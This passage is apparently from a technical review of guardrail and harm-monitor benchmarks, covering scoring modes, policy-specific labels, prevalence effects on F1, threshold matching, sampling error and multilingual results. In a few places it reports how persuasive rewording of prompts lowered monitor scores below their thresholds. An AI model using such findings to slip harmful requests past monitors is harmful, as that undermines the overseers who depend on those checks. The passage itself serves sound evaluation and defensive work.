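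The Qwen Team reports an average of 90.0 for the 8B Qwen3Guard model, the highest in its comparison. This average uses the better mode for each benchmark, which was loose for ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation and strict for the other five. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard-Qwen-7B's 87.0. The smallest Qwen3Guard model, with 0.6 billion parameters, has a reported average of 88.1, which would put it ahead of rivals more than ten times its size. With one mode used throughout, its average is at most about 84.7, below both PolyGuard-Qwen-7B and WildGuard (85.8).

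The team discloses the method in a note to its table and justifies it on the grounds that no single setting can match both Aegis's strict policy and OpenAI Moderation's permissive one. That is a fair argument for having two modes, since a company that knows its own policy can pick the suitable one before launch, but it is a weaker argument for the average. The 90.0 is the score of a guardrail whose user always picks the right mode, and the team compared it with guardrails that had no such choice. Some of those might also have scored higher with a setting adjusted to each benchmark.

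The team's own experiment suggests how much of the gain comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark. The team trained a 4B model with and without the controversial label. Without the label, the published scores on the seven prompt benchmarks average 85.8. With it, they average 85.6 in strict mode, 85.1 in loose mode and 89.4 when the better mode is used for each benchmark. The third label let the user move the boundary, but it did not raise the average score in either fixed mode.

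The averaging makes little difference on responses. The reported average for the 8B model is 83.9, compared with 83.6 using strict mode throughout and 82.4 using loose mode. All three scores are above the 79.9 of WildGuard, the best of the other guardrails. Qwen3Guard therefore keeps its lead on English responses when the mode is fixed, although the 8B model loses its lead on English prompts.

### Blocking the prompt or checking the answer

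Benchmarks disagree more about prompts than about responses. The Qwen Team hypothesises that this is because benchmark makers have different attitudes to risk. Some want the guardrail to reject a risky prompt before the model sees it, even if the answer might have been harmless ("prevent at source"). Others prefer to let a borderline prompt through on the assumption that the model will respond safely, and then judge the response ("trust but verify").

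A user who asks how a well-known poison affects the body may be a novelist, a student or someone planning a poisoning. A benchmark maker who wants to block risky requests before the model answers may label the prompt harmful, while one who prefers to check the answer may label it harmless. They could still agree about the response, because a general explanation of symptoms is clearly different from advice on poisoning somebody. The Qwen Team's hypothesis would explain why the choice of mode matters much less for responses, but the team did not test it.

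The right approach for a product depends on how often its main model refuses and whether an output guard checks the answers. A prompt's label can therefore depend on assumptions about the rest of the product, even though the guardrail under test receives only the prompt.

Berlin and Swanda deal with this by giving each conversation two labels, one for intent and one for content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the model refuses, the intent is harmful but the content is not. If a user asks for a summary of a public forum thread that contains abuse, the content may be harmful although the intent is innocent. A company investigating repeat abusers needs the intent label, while one that only wants to shield users from harmful text needs the content label. A benchmark with a single label per conversation cannot meet both needs, and a guardrail designed for one purpose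 scores lower on a benchmark designed for the other.

### A platform with its own rules

The Roblox benchmark, RobloxGuard-Eval, shows how far scores can fall when a policy is unusual. Roblox has 25 categories of violation. Some, such as terrorism and hate speech, are familiar from other policies. Others reflect a platform with many young users, and cover political figures, profanity, requests for donations and attempts to direct users to other sites. Nandwana and colleagues tested their own guardrail and six other models on it:

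| Model | F1 on RobloxGuard-Eval | F1 on WildGuardTest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.6 | 80.6 |
| GPT-4o | 66.3 | 73.1 |
| ShieldGemma | 55.5 | 77.8 |
| BingoGuard | 25.9 | 80.1 |
| NemoGuard | 23.6 | 75.7 |
| WildGuard | 15.1 | 75.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.5 | 70.2 |

The seven models' scores differ by up to about 10 points on WildGuardTest and by up to 76 on the Roblox benchmark. Categories missing from the guardrails' own policies explain only part of this. Of the benchmark's 892 violations, 295 concern real-world sensitive events, political figures, profanity or directing users off the platform, which a general-purpose policy may well allow. But a guardrail that missed all 295, caught every other violation and raised no false alarms would still have an F1 of 0.80. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 scored far lower, so they must also have missed most of the violations in the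 more familiar categories. The published scores are not enough to tell whether Roblox prohibits much milder content in those categories too, or whether these guardrails would miss the same content under any policy.

Nandwana and colleagues say their model adapts to policies it has not seen. Its result on RobloxGuard-Eval is weak evidence for that, because they generated much of its training data from Roblox's policy. When they trained the same model without this synthetic data, its F1 on the benchmark fell from 79.6 to 20.3, about the level of the outside guardrails. Training can evidently teach a guardrail a platform's rules, and the high score reflects that training.

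### Supplying the policy with the item

When hidden differences in policy make scores hard to compare, one remedy is to state the policy and give it to the guardrail. Two large benchmarks do this to different extents.

*POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) bases every label on a published rule. This benchmark is unrelated to the PolyGuard-Qwen-7B model above. The researchers collected more than 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies, and used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules in more than 400 risk categories. The rules cover eight domains, including social media, finance, law and education. For each rule, a language model with weak safety training wrote examples meant to break it. A model then edited each unsafe example as little as possible to make its purpose harmless. These pairs make up a dataset of over 100,000 items, and they prevent a guardrail from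 scoring well just by reacting to alarming words. The labels come largely from this procedure, so an example that failed to break its rule could still be labelled "unsafe".

Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails and found large differences between domains. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62 to 66 out of 100 on the three groups of social-media items and 5.3 on items based on the EU AI Act. A 3B version of IBM's Granite Guardian performed best in finance, law and education, while a guardrail built on GPT-4o performed best on social media. The guardrails' average F1 on Instagram's rules was 72 for hate speech and only 27 for identity misrepresentation, which general-purpose policies cover less often.

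These guardrails ran in their default configurations, so they apparently did not receive the rules behind the labels. POLY-GUARD thus shows readers its policies but leaves each guardrail to apply its maker's. A low score may mean that the guardrail failed to recognise a violation, or that it was never given the rule against the behaviour. Kang and colleagues also acknowledge that most of their policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

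Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, give the guardrail the policy together with the item. Their benchmark has 1,000 conversations of about 13 turns each, in ten domains such as fraud, privacy and defamation. Each conversation comes with three policies:

- The simplest policy has about 16 separate rules. Some apply to the conversation, and others are on the same topic but do not apply.
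- A longer policy adds exceptions, which can cancel a violation, and conditions, which can turn permitted behaviour into a violation. It has about 29 rules.
- The third policy has a similar structure and about 33 rules, but uses invented concepts and terms that the guardrail has to learn from the text.

The guardrail must list every rule that the conversation breaks, usually five to seven. Language models wrote the conversations and policies. Three models that had not written the policy then voted on whether the conversation broke each rule. Human experts reviewed random samples and agreed with the models' labels more than 90% of the time. The researchers removed the reviewed cases that the experts disputed or found ambiguous.

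GPT-5.5, the best model overall, listed exactly the right rules in 54.0% of cases with the simplest policy, 35.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 12.9% with invented concepts. These percentages exclude the 7.9% of cases it refused to process. gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, a guardrail model designed to read a policy, did so in 38.6%, 2.0% and 0.2% of cases, respectively.

Exact match is a strict standard because an error on any one rule makes the whole answer wrong. If a model's errors were independent and equally likely on every rule, GPT-5.5's scores of 54.0% on 16 rules and 35.3% on 29 rules would both correspond to about 96% accuracy per rule, so the longer list alone could account for the drop. With invented concepts, the figure would be about 94%. A product that blocks a conversation after any violation needs the guardrail to find only one, but a moderator who has to tell a user which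 rules they broke needs the whole list.

The smaller model had trouble mainly with handling a whole policy at once. When Zhang and colleagues asked about one rule at a time and supplied only the relevant context, gpt-oss-safeguard-120B's exact-match rate with exceptions and conditions rose from 2.0% to 42.3%, but this method needs many more calls to the model. There is no human baseline to show how well a trained moderator would do on the same task.

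### Safety judgement or rule-following

When a benchmark supplies a policy with each item, the guardrail no longer needs its own definition of harm. Zhang and colleagues criticise an earlier benchmark, DynaBench, because many of its rules, such as a ban on emojis, have little to do with safety. But their own third kind of policy uses invented concepts so that a model cannot rely on prior knowledge of harm. With these policies, the benchmark tests how well a guardrail reads and applies rules, even if the conversation is about fraud or privacy.

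In one sample conversation, a user wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. The chatbot gives some technical help and, in nearly every reply, tells the user to consult a lawyer. According to the benchmark, the chatbot broke six of the 17 rules, though some readers would call its replies fairly responsible. A guardrail that passed the conversation because of the warnings would therefore be wrong by the benchmark's labels.

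Following rules still takes some judgement, because a guardrail has to understand the conversation as well as the rule. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 sometimes mistook a statement that the chatbot had only quoted or denied for the chatbot's own view. The test does not measure whether the guardrail would recognise a harm that the policy omits.

A more direct test is to change the policy and keep the item the same. For each unsafe item, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, deleted only the rules it broke. The correct label was then "safe", because nothing in the remaining policy forbade the content. Qwen3-4B, a small general model, correctly switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard-8B, a guardrail trained to apply custom policies, did so in only 36%. Two benchmarks for image guardrails use similar designs. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) scores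 whether a model changes its decision about the same image under a different policy, and *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) tests models under five policies.

DynaGuard's 36% is a serious failure for a company that wants only its own rules enforced. If the company deletes a rule because its customers need the content, the guardrail will often keep blocking that content. But a company with a short, incomplete policy might want a guardrail that still flags dangerous content after the relevant rule is removed. The deletion test counts both cases as errors. To distinguish them, a tester would have to separate items that nearly every policy forbids from items that only the deleted rule forbade.

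Li and colleagues also shuffled the rules without changing their wording, which should not affect a guardrail whether it follows the supplied rules or relies on its own criteria for harm. DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%. A benchmark that supplies a policy therefore has to fix or vary the order of the rules as well as their content, since a single order can favour one guardrail by several percentage points.

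## Metrics, thresholds and the share of harmful items

F1 depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the test set, and benchmark makers choose very different shares. Two testers can therefore publish very different F1 scores for the same guardrail, even if they agree on the safety policy and on every label.

### One guardrail, four F1 scores

Let *p* be the prevalence, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. As shares of the whole test set, the true positives are *pr*, the false negatives *p*(1 − *r*) and the false positives (1 − *p*)*f*. Substituting these into F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) gives

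F1 = 2*pr* / (*p*(1 + *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*)

A guardrail with a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.05 has an F1 score of 0.90 / (0.95 + 0.025), or 0.92, on a test set where half the items are harmful. The table applies the same formula to other test sets of 10,000 items.

| Prevalence | Harmful items | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
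| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 7% | 700 | 630 | 465 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

About 7% of ToxicChat's prompts are toxic, so this guardrail would score about 0.70 there and 0.92 on a balanced set, with the same error rates on both. (Real datasets also differ in how hard their items are, which changes the error rates themselves.)

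Precision falls as harmful items become rarer. The number of correct alarms for each false one is *p* / (1 − *p*) multiplied by *r* / *f*, where *p* is the share of harmful items, *r* is recall and *f* is the false positive rate. For this guardrail, *r* / *f* is 18, while *p* / (1 − *p*) drops from 1 at 50% prevalence to about 0.001 at 0.1%. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, about 24 of every 25 references that GPT-5.1 flags would be false alarms if 2% of references were bad. That implies an *r* / *f* of about 2, so GPT-5.1 is only about twice as likely to flag a bad reference as a good one.

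*HALLMARK* also points out that the order of tools by precision is the same at any prevalence, because it depends only on *r* / *f*. The order by F1 can change. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) tested several guardrail models on part of the OpenAI Moderation dataset, with 390 harmful and 1,128 harmless prompts. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B scored 0.743 and Shieldstral, a small guard from Mistral AI, scored 0.733. After the researchers repeated harmful prompts at random until the two classes were equal in size, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B rose only to 0.750, while Shieldstral rose to 0.886.

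Solving the F1 formula for both mixes suggests that Shieldstral had a recall of about 0.99 and a false positive rate of about 0.25, while GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B had a recall of roughly 0.60 and a false positive rate of roughly 0.01. The original mix happened to give these very different guardrails nearly the same F1.

If a benchmark publishes recall and the false positive rate, readers can calculate precision and F1 for any share of harmful items, which they can't do from F1 alone. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour, reports precision calculated for a stated share.

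### Test sets with only harmful prompts

A guardrail that flags everything has a recall and a false positive rate of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*), where *p* is the share of harmful items. This is 0.13 when 7% of items are harmful, 0.67 when 50% are, and 1.00 when all are.

Some popular prompt sets contain only harmful prompts. Ovalle and colleagues count 239 harmful requests and no safe ones in HarmBench, and SimpleSafetyTests has no safe prompts either. False alarms therefore cannot lower a guardrail's score on these two sets, which are among the seven prompt benchmarks in the Qwen Team's averages. Harmful items make up 31% of the OpenAI Moderation prompts, 44% of both WildGuardTest and XSTest, and 54% of Aegis 2.0.

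On a set with only harmful items, precision is always 1, so F1 depends only on recall *r* and equals 2*r* / (1 + *r*). For example, a guardrail that misses half the prompts has a recall of 0.5 but an F1 of 0.67. GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's F1 of 0.698 on HarmBench's original labels means it caught only about 54% of the requests.

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) sampled about 100 harmful and 100 harmless items from each of seven datasets and had every model judge the same items. Llama-3.1-8B missed 7.7% of the harmful items and Gemma-2-9B 7.5%. On the harmful items alone, both would have an F1 of 0.96, even though Llama wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items and Gemma 27%.

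### Reading each guardrail at its own default

Lowering a guardrail's threshold, the score at which it flags an item, makes it flag more harmful items but also more harmless ones. Each developer chooses the default threshold, and there is no convention for how cautious it should be. Differences between guardrails' results at their default thresholds therefore partly reflect how cautious their developers were.

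To remove that difference, a tester can set each guardrail's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless items, and then compare recall. Ovalle and colleagues, who work at the AI company Reflection, did this for their own guard, Iris Content Guard, and seven other models. These are some of their results on 3,195 user requests:

| Model | F1 at default | Harmless requests flagged at default | Harmful requests caught, 5% limit | Harmful requests caught, 10% limit |
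|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Content Guard | 88.8 | 11.6% | 78.6% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 88.5 | 8.6% | 46.6% | 87.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.7 | 11.1% | 51.2% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 86.1 | 7.7% | 66.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 76.5 | 4.8% | 66.1% | 74.9% |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 73.5 | 17.4% | 40.4% | 55.3% |

At default settings, DeepSeek is 12 points ahead of GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B. If each may flag at most 5% of harmless requests, DeepSeek is almost 20 points behind, but it leads again at a 10% limit. DeepSeek flags 148 harmless requests by default, and the 5% limit allows only 85. Under that limit, it misses 602 of the 1,291 harmful requests it catches by default.

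DeepSeek loses so many because it reasons at length before giving a verdict. The testers used the probability it assigned to the "violating" verdict as its score, and after long reasoning that probability is usually close to 0 or 1. Many harmful and harmless items then get almost the same score, and no threshold can separate them. Less reasoning sometimes helped. At the 5% limit, Qwen3.8-27B caught 70.6% of harmful requests on a low-effort setting and 66.1% on its highest.

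This comparison favours Iris Content Guard because its developer, Reflection, trained it to produce scores, wrote the policy and built the test set. The other models' scores come from a workaround that their makers may never have intended. But the reversals among those other models don't depend on Iris Content Guard, and they would matter to a company that can review only a few false alarms.

The right limit on false positives depends on the product. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports recall at false positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because most real prompts are harmless and even a modest rate can make a safeguard unusable. A threshold can also become outdated when developers update the model. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies guardrails that read a model's internal activity and keep their old threshold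 after an update. It counts a guardrail as damaged if its false positive rate at least doubles or falls by at least half.

### Curves and verdict-only services

Some metrics cover all thresholds instead of relying on one. A ROC curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so random guessing gives an area of 0.5.

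The area under the ROC curve does not depend on the share of harmful items in the test set. Suppose three harmful items score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The first harmful item scores higher than all three harmless ones, and the other two each score higher than two. The harmful item therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an area of 0.78. If the test set had ten copies of each harmless item, the harmful item would score higher in 70 of 90 pairs, and the area would still be 0.78.

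The area under a precision-recall curve changes with prevalence. One common way to calculate it, average precision, ranks items from highest to lowest score and averages the precision at each harmful item. In the small set, these precisions are 1, 2/3 and 3/4, which average 0.81. With ten copies of each harmless item, they are 1, 2/12 and 3/13, which average 0.47. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) notes that a scorer with no skill gets an average precision equal to the base rate. An average precision of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance on a balanced set, but far better than chance if 1% of items are harmful.

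Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from false positive rates too high for any product, such as 40% or 70%, so a guardrail can have a larger area than another and still perform worse at the rates a product could use. Ovalle and colleagues therefore also report the area for false positive rates from 0 to 10% alone. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) found, in an exploratory result, that choosing a monitor by an operational objective could work better than choosing it by the full area.

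All these methods need a numeric score. A hosted service that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" gives one point on the curve, because outside testers cannot change its threshold. Kang and colleagues left out precision-recall areas partly for this reason. With an open model, testers can often construct a score, as *TWGuard* (2026) does from the probability of the first token (word fragment) of the guard's answer. Kang and colleagues doubt that such probabilities are calibrated, which would mean that 80% of items scored 0.8 are harmful. Poor calibration would not change either area, since both depend only on the order of the scores, but it matters to anyone who reads a score as a probability.

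A tester can include a verdict-only service in a matched comparison by measuring its false positive rate and adjusting the other guardrails to match that rate.

### Harm monitors against a model's own refusals

Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, October 2026) used this method to test harm monitors, which are classifiers that read a model's internal activity and estimate whether a prompt is harmful. Supporters hope that a monitor will recognise harmful requests that the model answers. It is hard to tell from recall alone whether a monitor does better than the model's own refusals, because any monitor catches more harmful prompts by flagging more prompts.

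The researchers ran 15 open models on 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts and counted each refusal as a flag. The prompts had been reworded to make the harmful ones look more innocent and the harmless ones more suspicious. The median model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. For each model, the researchers then set every monitor's threshold so that it flagged the same number of harmless prompts as the model had refused.

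| Detector | Harmful prompts caught (median) | Median gain over refusal, in points | Models where it beat / lost to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own refusal | 32.1% | – | – |
| Latent Guard, read at the end of the request | 22.5% | −10.2 | 0 / 13 |
| Latent Guard, read just before the reply | 43.9% | +7.4 | 12 / 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 39.5% | +6.8 | 9 / 2 |
| Jev, a hosted model that returns a probability | 66.8% | +30 | 15 / 0 |

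The last column counts only differences whose 95% interval excludes zero. The gains are medians of the 15 per-model differences, so they don't equal the differences between the median catch rates (43.9 minus 32.1 is 11.8, but the reported gain is 7.4).

Latent Guard, an existing monitor, improved on the model's own refusals only when it read the model's activity just before the reply. Mishra and colleagues argue that at that point it mostly picks up the model's decision to refuse, including near-refusals. Their method of counting refusals supports this, because it searched replies for set phrases and missed refusals worded differently. Another language model checked 135 replies to harmful prompts that the phrase list had counted as answers, and found that only 13 gave harmful help. Part of the 7.4-point gain therefore comes from the phrase list undercounting refusals.

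The same monitors look much better when their thresholds are not matched on hard prompts. When the researchers set the threshold on ordinary harmless prompts instead, one monitor flagged 72% of the harmful prompts that models had answered after persuasive rewording. But it also flagged 35% of the reworded harmless prompts, while the models refused 4.5% of them. Readers given only the 72% figure could conclude that the monitor can reliably detect harmful prompts despite the rewording.

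The result of matching therefore depends on which harmless prompts are used to set the threshold. For one monitor, trained on 2,000 examples of each class and read at the end of the request, the median gain over refusal was 47 points when the threshold was set on harmless prompts with alarming words. When it was set on harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks, the monitor did 8 points worse than refusal. A figure for recall at a 5% false positive rate is incomplete unless the tester states which harmless prompts were used to measure that rate.

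A guardrail can rank prompts well and still miss harmful ones if its threshold is badly set. Persuasive rewording barely changed how well Llama Guard 3's scores ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones. But after the rewording, it flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form, because most of the scores had dropped below the default threshold.

### Averaging across datasets

A guardrail tested on several datasets has several F1 scores, and the headline figure is usually an average. ToxicChat supplied 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts in the suite that Artificial Analysis used, so weighting by the number of items would give it 70% of the total. The company weighted its three datasets equally to prevent this. With these invented scores, the two methods disagree about which guardrail is better:

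| | Guardrail X | Guardrail Y |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardTest | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| XSTest | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Average, equal weight per dataset | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average, weighted by items | 0.78 | 0.76 |

The choice of average also changes rankings in published results. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) weights scores on five prompt benchmarks by their number of items. Llama Guard 3 averages 68.0 on this measure, behind the permissive version of Aegis Guard at 73.5. A plain mean puts Llama Guard 3 ahead, 75.9 to 74.5. Its best score is 98.9 on HarmBench, a small set with no harmless prompts, which counts for a fifth of the plain mean. WildGuard trails GuardReasoner-3B by almost three points in the weighted average but is level with it in the plain mean. The 7B version of the paper's own guardrail ranks first on both, so the paper's main claim doesn't depend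 on which average is used.

A tester could also pool all the items into one confusion table and calculate a single F1. In the Artificial Analysis suite, ToxicChat would supply about 80% of the harmless prompts, so the pooled false positive rate would mostly reflect results on ToxicChat. WildGuardTest would supply about 57% of the harmful prompts and ToxicChat about 27%, so the pooled recall would mostly reflect results on WildGuardTest.

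None of these weightings suits every buyer. Weighting each dataset equally makes one hand-written XSTest prompt count as much as 11 real ToxicChat prompts. This is reasonable for a buyer who worries mainly about over-refusal, but odd for one who wants to predict performance on ordinary traffic. Buyers can apply their own weights to the individual scores.

### The cost of a miss and of a wrong block

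F1 ignores what a miss and a false alarm cost. The expected cost per request takes both into account:

prevalence × (1 − recall) × cost of a miss + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate × cost of a wrong block

Suppose that 1% of requests are harmful. Guard A has a recall of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.10, and guard B has 0.80 and 0.01. Let a wrong block cost 1 and a miss cost *M*. The expected costs are then

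- guard A: 0.01 × 0.05 × *M* + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.0005*M* + 0.099
- guard B: 0.01 × 0.20 × *M* + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.002*M* + 0.0099

A is the better choice if 0.0015*M is greater than 0.0891, which means that a miss must be more than about 59 times as bad as a wrong block. This break-even ratio is about 5 at 10% prevalence and about 600 at 0.1%.

F1 cannot account for this choice. A scores 0.93 and B 0.88 on a balanced benchmark, but at 1% prevalence A drops to 0.16 and B to 0.57. A company that considers a miss 200 times as bad as a wrong block should still choose A at that prevalence, despite its much lower F1.

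The formula also applies to the trivial policies of blocking nothing and blocking everything. At 1% prevalence, blocking nothing gives a loss of 0.01*M*, which is the lowest if a miss is less than about 1.2 times as bad as a wrong block. Blocking everything gives a loss of 0.99, which is the lowest if a miss is more than about 1,800 times as bad.

Hu applies the same formula to six general-purpose models acting as moderators. Qwen2.5-32B has the lowest expected cost in most conditions, but OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of harmful items and flags only 10% of harmless ones, has the lowest when harmful content is rare. Hu does not compare the models with flagging nothing. At 5% prevalence, with misses and false alarms weighted equally, OLMo's expected cost is about 0.12 per item, compared with 0.05 for flagging nothing. As misses are given more weight, Qwen2.5-32B becomes better than OLMo before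 OLMo becomes better than flagging nothing, so with Hu's average error rates OLMo is never the best of the three options.

The difficult part is deciding how to weigh a miss against a wrong block. Missing an insult does far less harm than missing weapon instructions, so a company may need a separate calculation for each category of harm. The harm from a miss also depends on the main model. If the main model refuses nine in ten of the harmful prompts that the guardrail misses, the average miss does about a tenth as much harm. But to choose between A and B, a buyer only needs to judge whether a miss is worse than 59 wrong blocks.

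### Sampling error

A second sample of similar items would give a slightly different score. If a guardrail catches 90 of 100 harmful items, the standard error of its recall is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 0.03. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors each way, from 0.84 to 0.96. With WildGuardTest's 754 harmful prompts, it would extend from 0.88 to 0.92. (This approximation breaks down when failures are very rare.)

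A benchmark with many items can still measure recall imprecisely if few of them are harmful. ToxicChat has over 5,000 test prompts, but only about 360 are toxic. It measures a false positive rate of 5% to within about 0.6 percentage points, but a recall of 90% only to within about 3.

F1 has no such simple formula, so testers often use the bootstrap. They draw items at random from the test set, with replacement, until they have a new set of the same size, and recalculate the score. They repeat this many times (2,000 in Hu's case) and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

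If the tester picked the threshold on the same data, the threshold is uncertain too. Mishra and colleagues refitted it in each of 1,000 bootstrap draws because about 24 flagged harmless prompts determined the threshold for a typical model. For Qwen2.5-7B, Latent Guard's gain just before the reply was 7.4 points, with an interval from −1.2 to +11.9, so the data for that model alone are consistent with no gain.

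Small samples can be enough to rank systems that differ greatly. Hu found that about 100 items per dataset gave nearly the same ranking as 200, but the F1 scores of the five ranked models ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. Distinguishing guardrails two points apart requires far more items, or better use of the same ones.

A paired test makes better use of them. If two guardrails judge the same items, those that both get right or both get wrong say nothing about which is better. McNemar's test looks only at the items on which exactly one of them is right. Suppose one guardrail is right on 900 of 1,000 items and another on 880. Treated as independent samples, the two scores differ by 2 points, give or take 2.7, which is inconclusive. What the paired test finds depends on how often they disagree:

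| | Few disagreements | Many disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first guardrail is right (*b*) | 30 | 110 |
| Only the second guardrail is right (*c*) | 10 | 90 |
| McNemar statistic, (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) | 10 | 2 |
| Chance of a gap at least this large if they are equally good | about 0.2% | about 16% |

The accuracy scores are identical in both columns, but only the first column gives good evidence of a real difference. Readers cannot run this test from a published table of percentages, because the table doesn't show how often the guardrails disagreed. They need the verdict on each item, which Hu has released for every model.

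McNemar's test on all items compares two guardrails' accuracy, which combines misses and false alarms. Running it on only the harmful items compares recall, and running it on only the harmless items compares false positive rates. To compare F1, testers can use a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the items, scores both guardrails on the same sample and records the difference in F1.

These methods usually assume that the items are independent, but many benchmarks contain several versions of one request or several turns of one conversation. A guardrail that misses one version will probably miss the others, so 1,000 such items provide less information than 1,000 unrelated ones. Resampling whole groups of related items accounts for this. Ovalle and colleagues kept each conversation together when they tested their thresholds on items not used to set them, and no model's recall at the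 5% limit changed by more than 1.2 points.

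## Difficulty tiers and unseen test items

A guardrail can score differently on two test sets that follow the same safety policy and have the same share of harmful items, because the items in one are harder. An item is hard if guardrails often classify it wrongly. Some benchmarks sort their items into difficulty tiers, with the items in each tier meant to be about equally hard, but they define difficulty in different ways. A guardrail may also classify an item correctly only because its developers trained it on that item.

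### What makes an item hard

Harmless items are hard when they look harmful. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes 25 safe prompts of each of ten types. One type uses words with two meanings, as in a question about where to buy a can of coke. Others cover violence in video games, the definition of a crime or the private details of fictional characters. The unsafe prompts are small edits of the safe ones, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person.

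The researchers tried the prompts on chat models of the time. These are the shares of safe prompts that two of the models refused outright:

| Type of safe prompt | Llama 2, original system prompt | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe contexts, such as games and sport | 96% | 0% |
| Definitions | 40% | 4% |
| Private details of fictional characters | 44% | 52% |
| Privacy questions about public figures and places | 12% | 8% |
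| All 250 safe prompts | 38% | 6.4% |

GPT-4 had almost no trouble with the prompt type that Llama 2 handled worst. With 25 prompts per type, small differences could be chance, but a gap between 96% and 0% is not. Llama 2's overall refusal rate also fell from 38% to 14% when the researchers removed its system prompt. An item's difficulty therefore depends on the system and its settings as well as on the text.

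Harmful items are hard to classify when they look harmless, for example when the user presents a request as business or research. Missing context makes both harmful and harmless items harder to classify. If a user asks how lockpicking works and claims to be an apprentice locksmith, a guardrail can't check the claim from the prompt alone.

Text length has no consistent effect on guard performance. The Qwen Team had reasoning models answer prompts from the BeaverTails test set and asked people to label the output, including the long, untidy reasoning text. WildGuard's F1 fell from 84.4 on BeaverTails' own responses to 71.4 on this output, but Llama Guard 3's rose from 67.9 to 72.0. In the TraceSafe study, guards did better on longer agent records.

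### Scores by language

The Qwen Team also tested guardrails on RTP-LX, a set of prompts in about 40 languages. These are some of the F1 scores:

| Guardrail | English | Chinese | Arabic | Average of 30 less common languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 93.9 | 80.6 | 17.3 | 37.5 |
| NemoGuard | 95.4 | 77.4 | 21.1 | 35.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 78.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 46.0 |
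| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 92.1 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 74.8 | 62.4 | 43.5 | 43.9 |

WildGuard scores slightly higher than PolyGuard-Qwen-7B in English but 68 points lower in Arabic. Llama Guard 3 has by far the lowest English score of these guardrails, but it beats WildGuard in Arabic because its score barely changes between the two languages. Qwen3Guard's two modes differ by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic, which suggests that the model puts many more of the Arabic prompts in its "controversial" class.

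The drop is smaller for responses. On a multilingual set of responses, WildGuard scores 74.5 in English and 44.4 in Arabic. An English score is therefore a poor guide to a guardrail's performance in another language, and a multilingual average depends heavily on which languages the tester includes.

For chat models, English prompts are sometimes harder to handle safely than prompts in other languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, tested 61 configurations of chat models on MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in ten languages. Of these, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of English prompts and 12.3% of Bengali ones.

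Some of the apparent difficulty comes from bad translation. In one MultiJail prompt, hot-wiring a car became warming a car. Native speakers rated 40 of 945 translated prompts as poor or unintelligible. If a translation removes the harm but the item keeps its "harmful" label, the benchmark counts a correct "safe" verdict as a miss.

### How benchmarks set tiers

The easiest way to set tiers is to ask the people who write the items, but their labels may not match how difficult the items are for models. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its 2026 work on statistical models for AI evaluation, describes estimates of how difficult each question in GPQA-Diamond, a science test, was for 22 language models. The median difficulty was almost the same for questions their writers had labelled hard undergraduate, hard graduate and expert. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for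 models, or that the labels may be wrong even for people. GPQA-Diamond is not a safety test, but there is no obvious reason to expect people who write safety prompts to be better at predicting what a classifier will miss.

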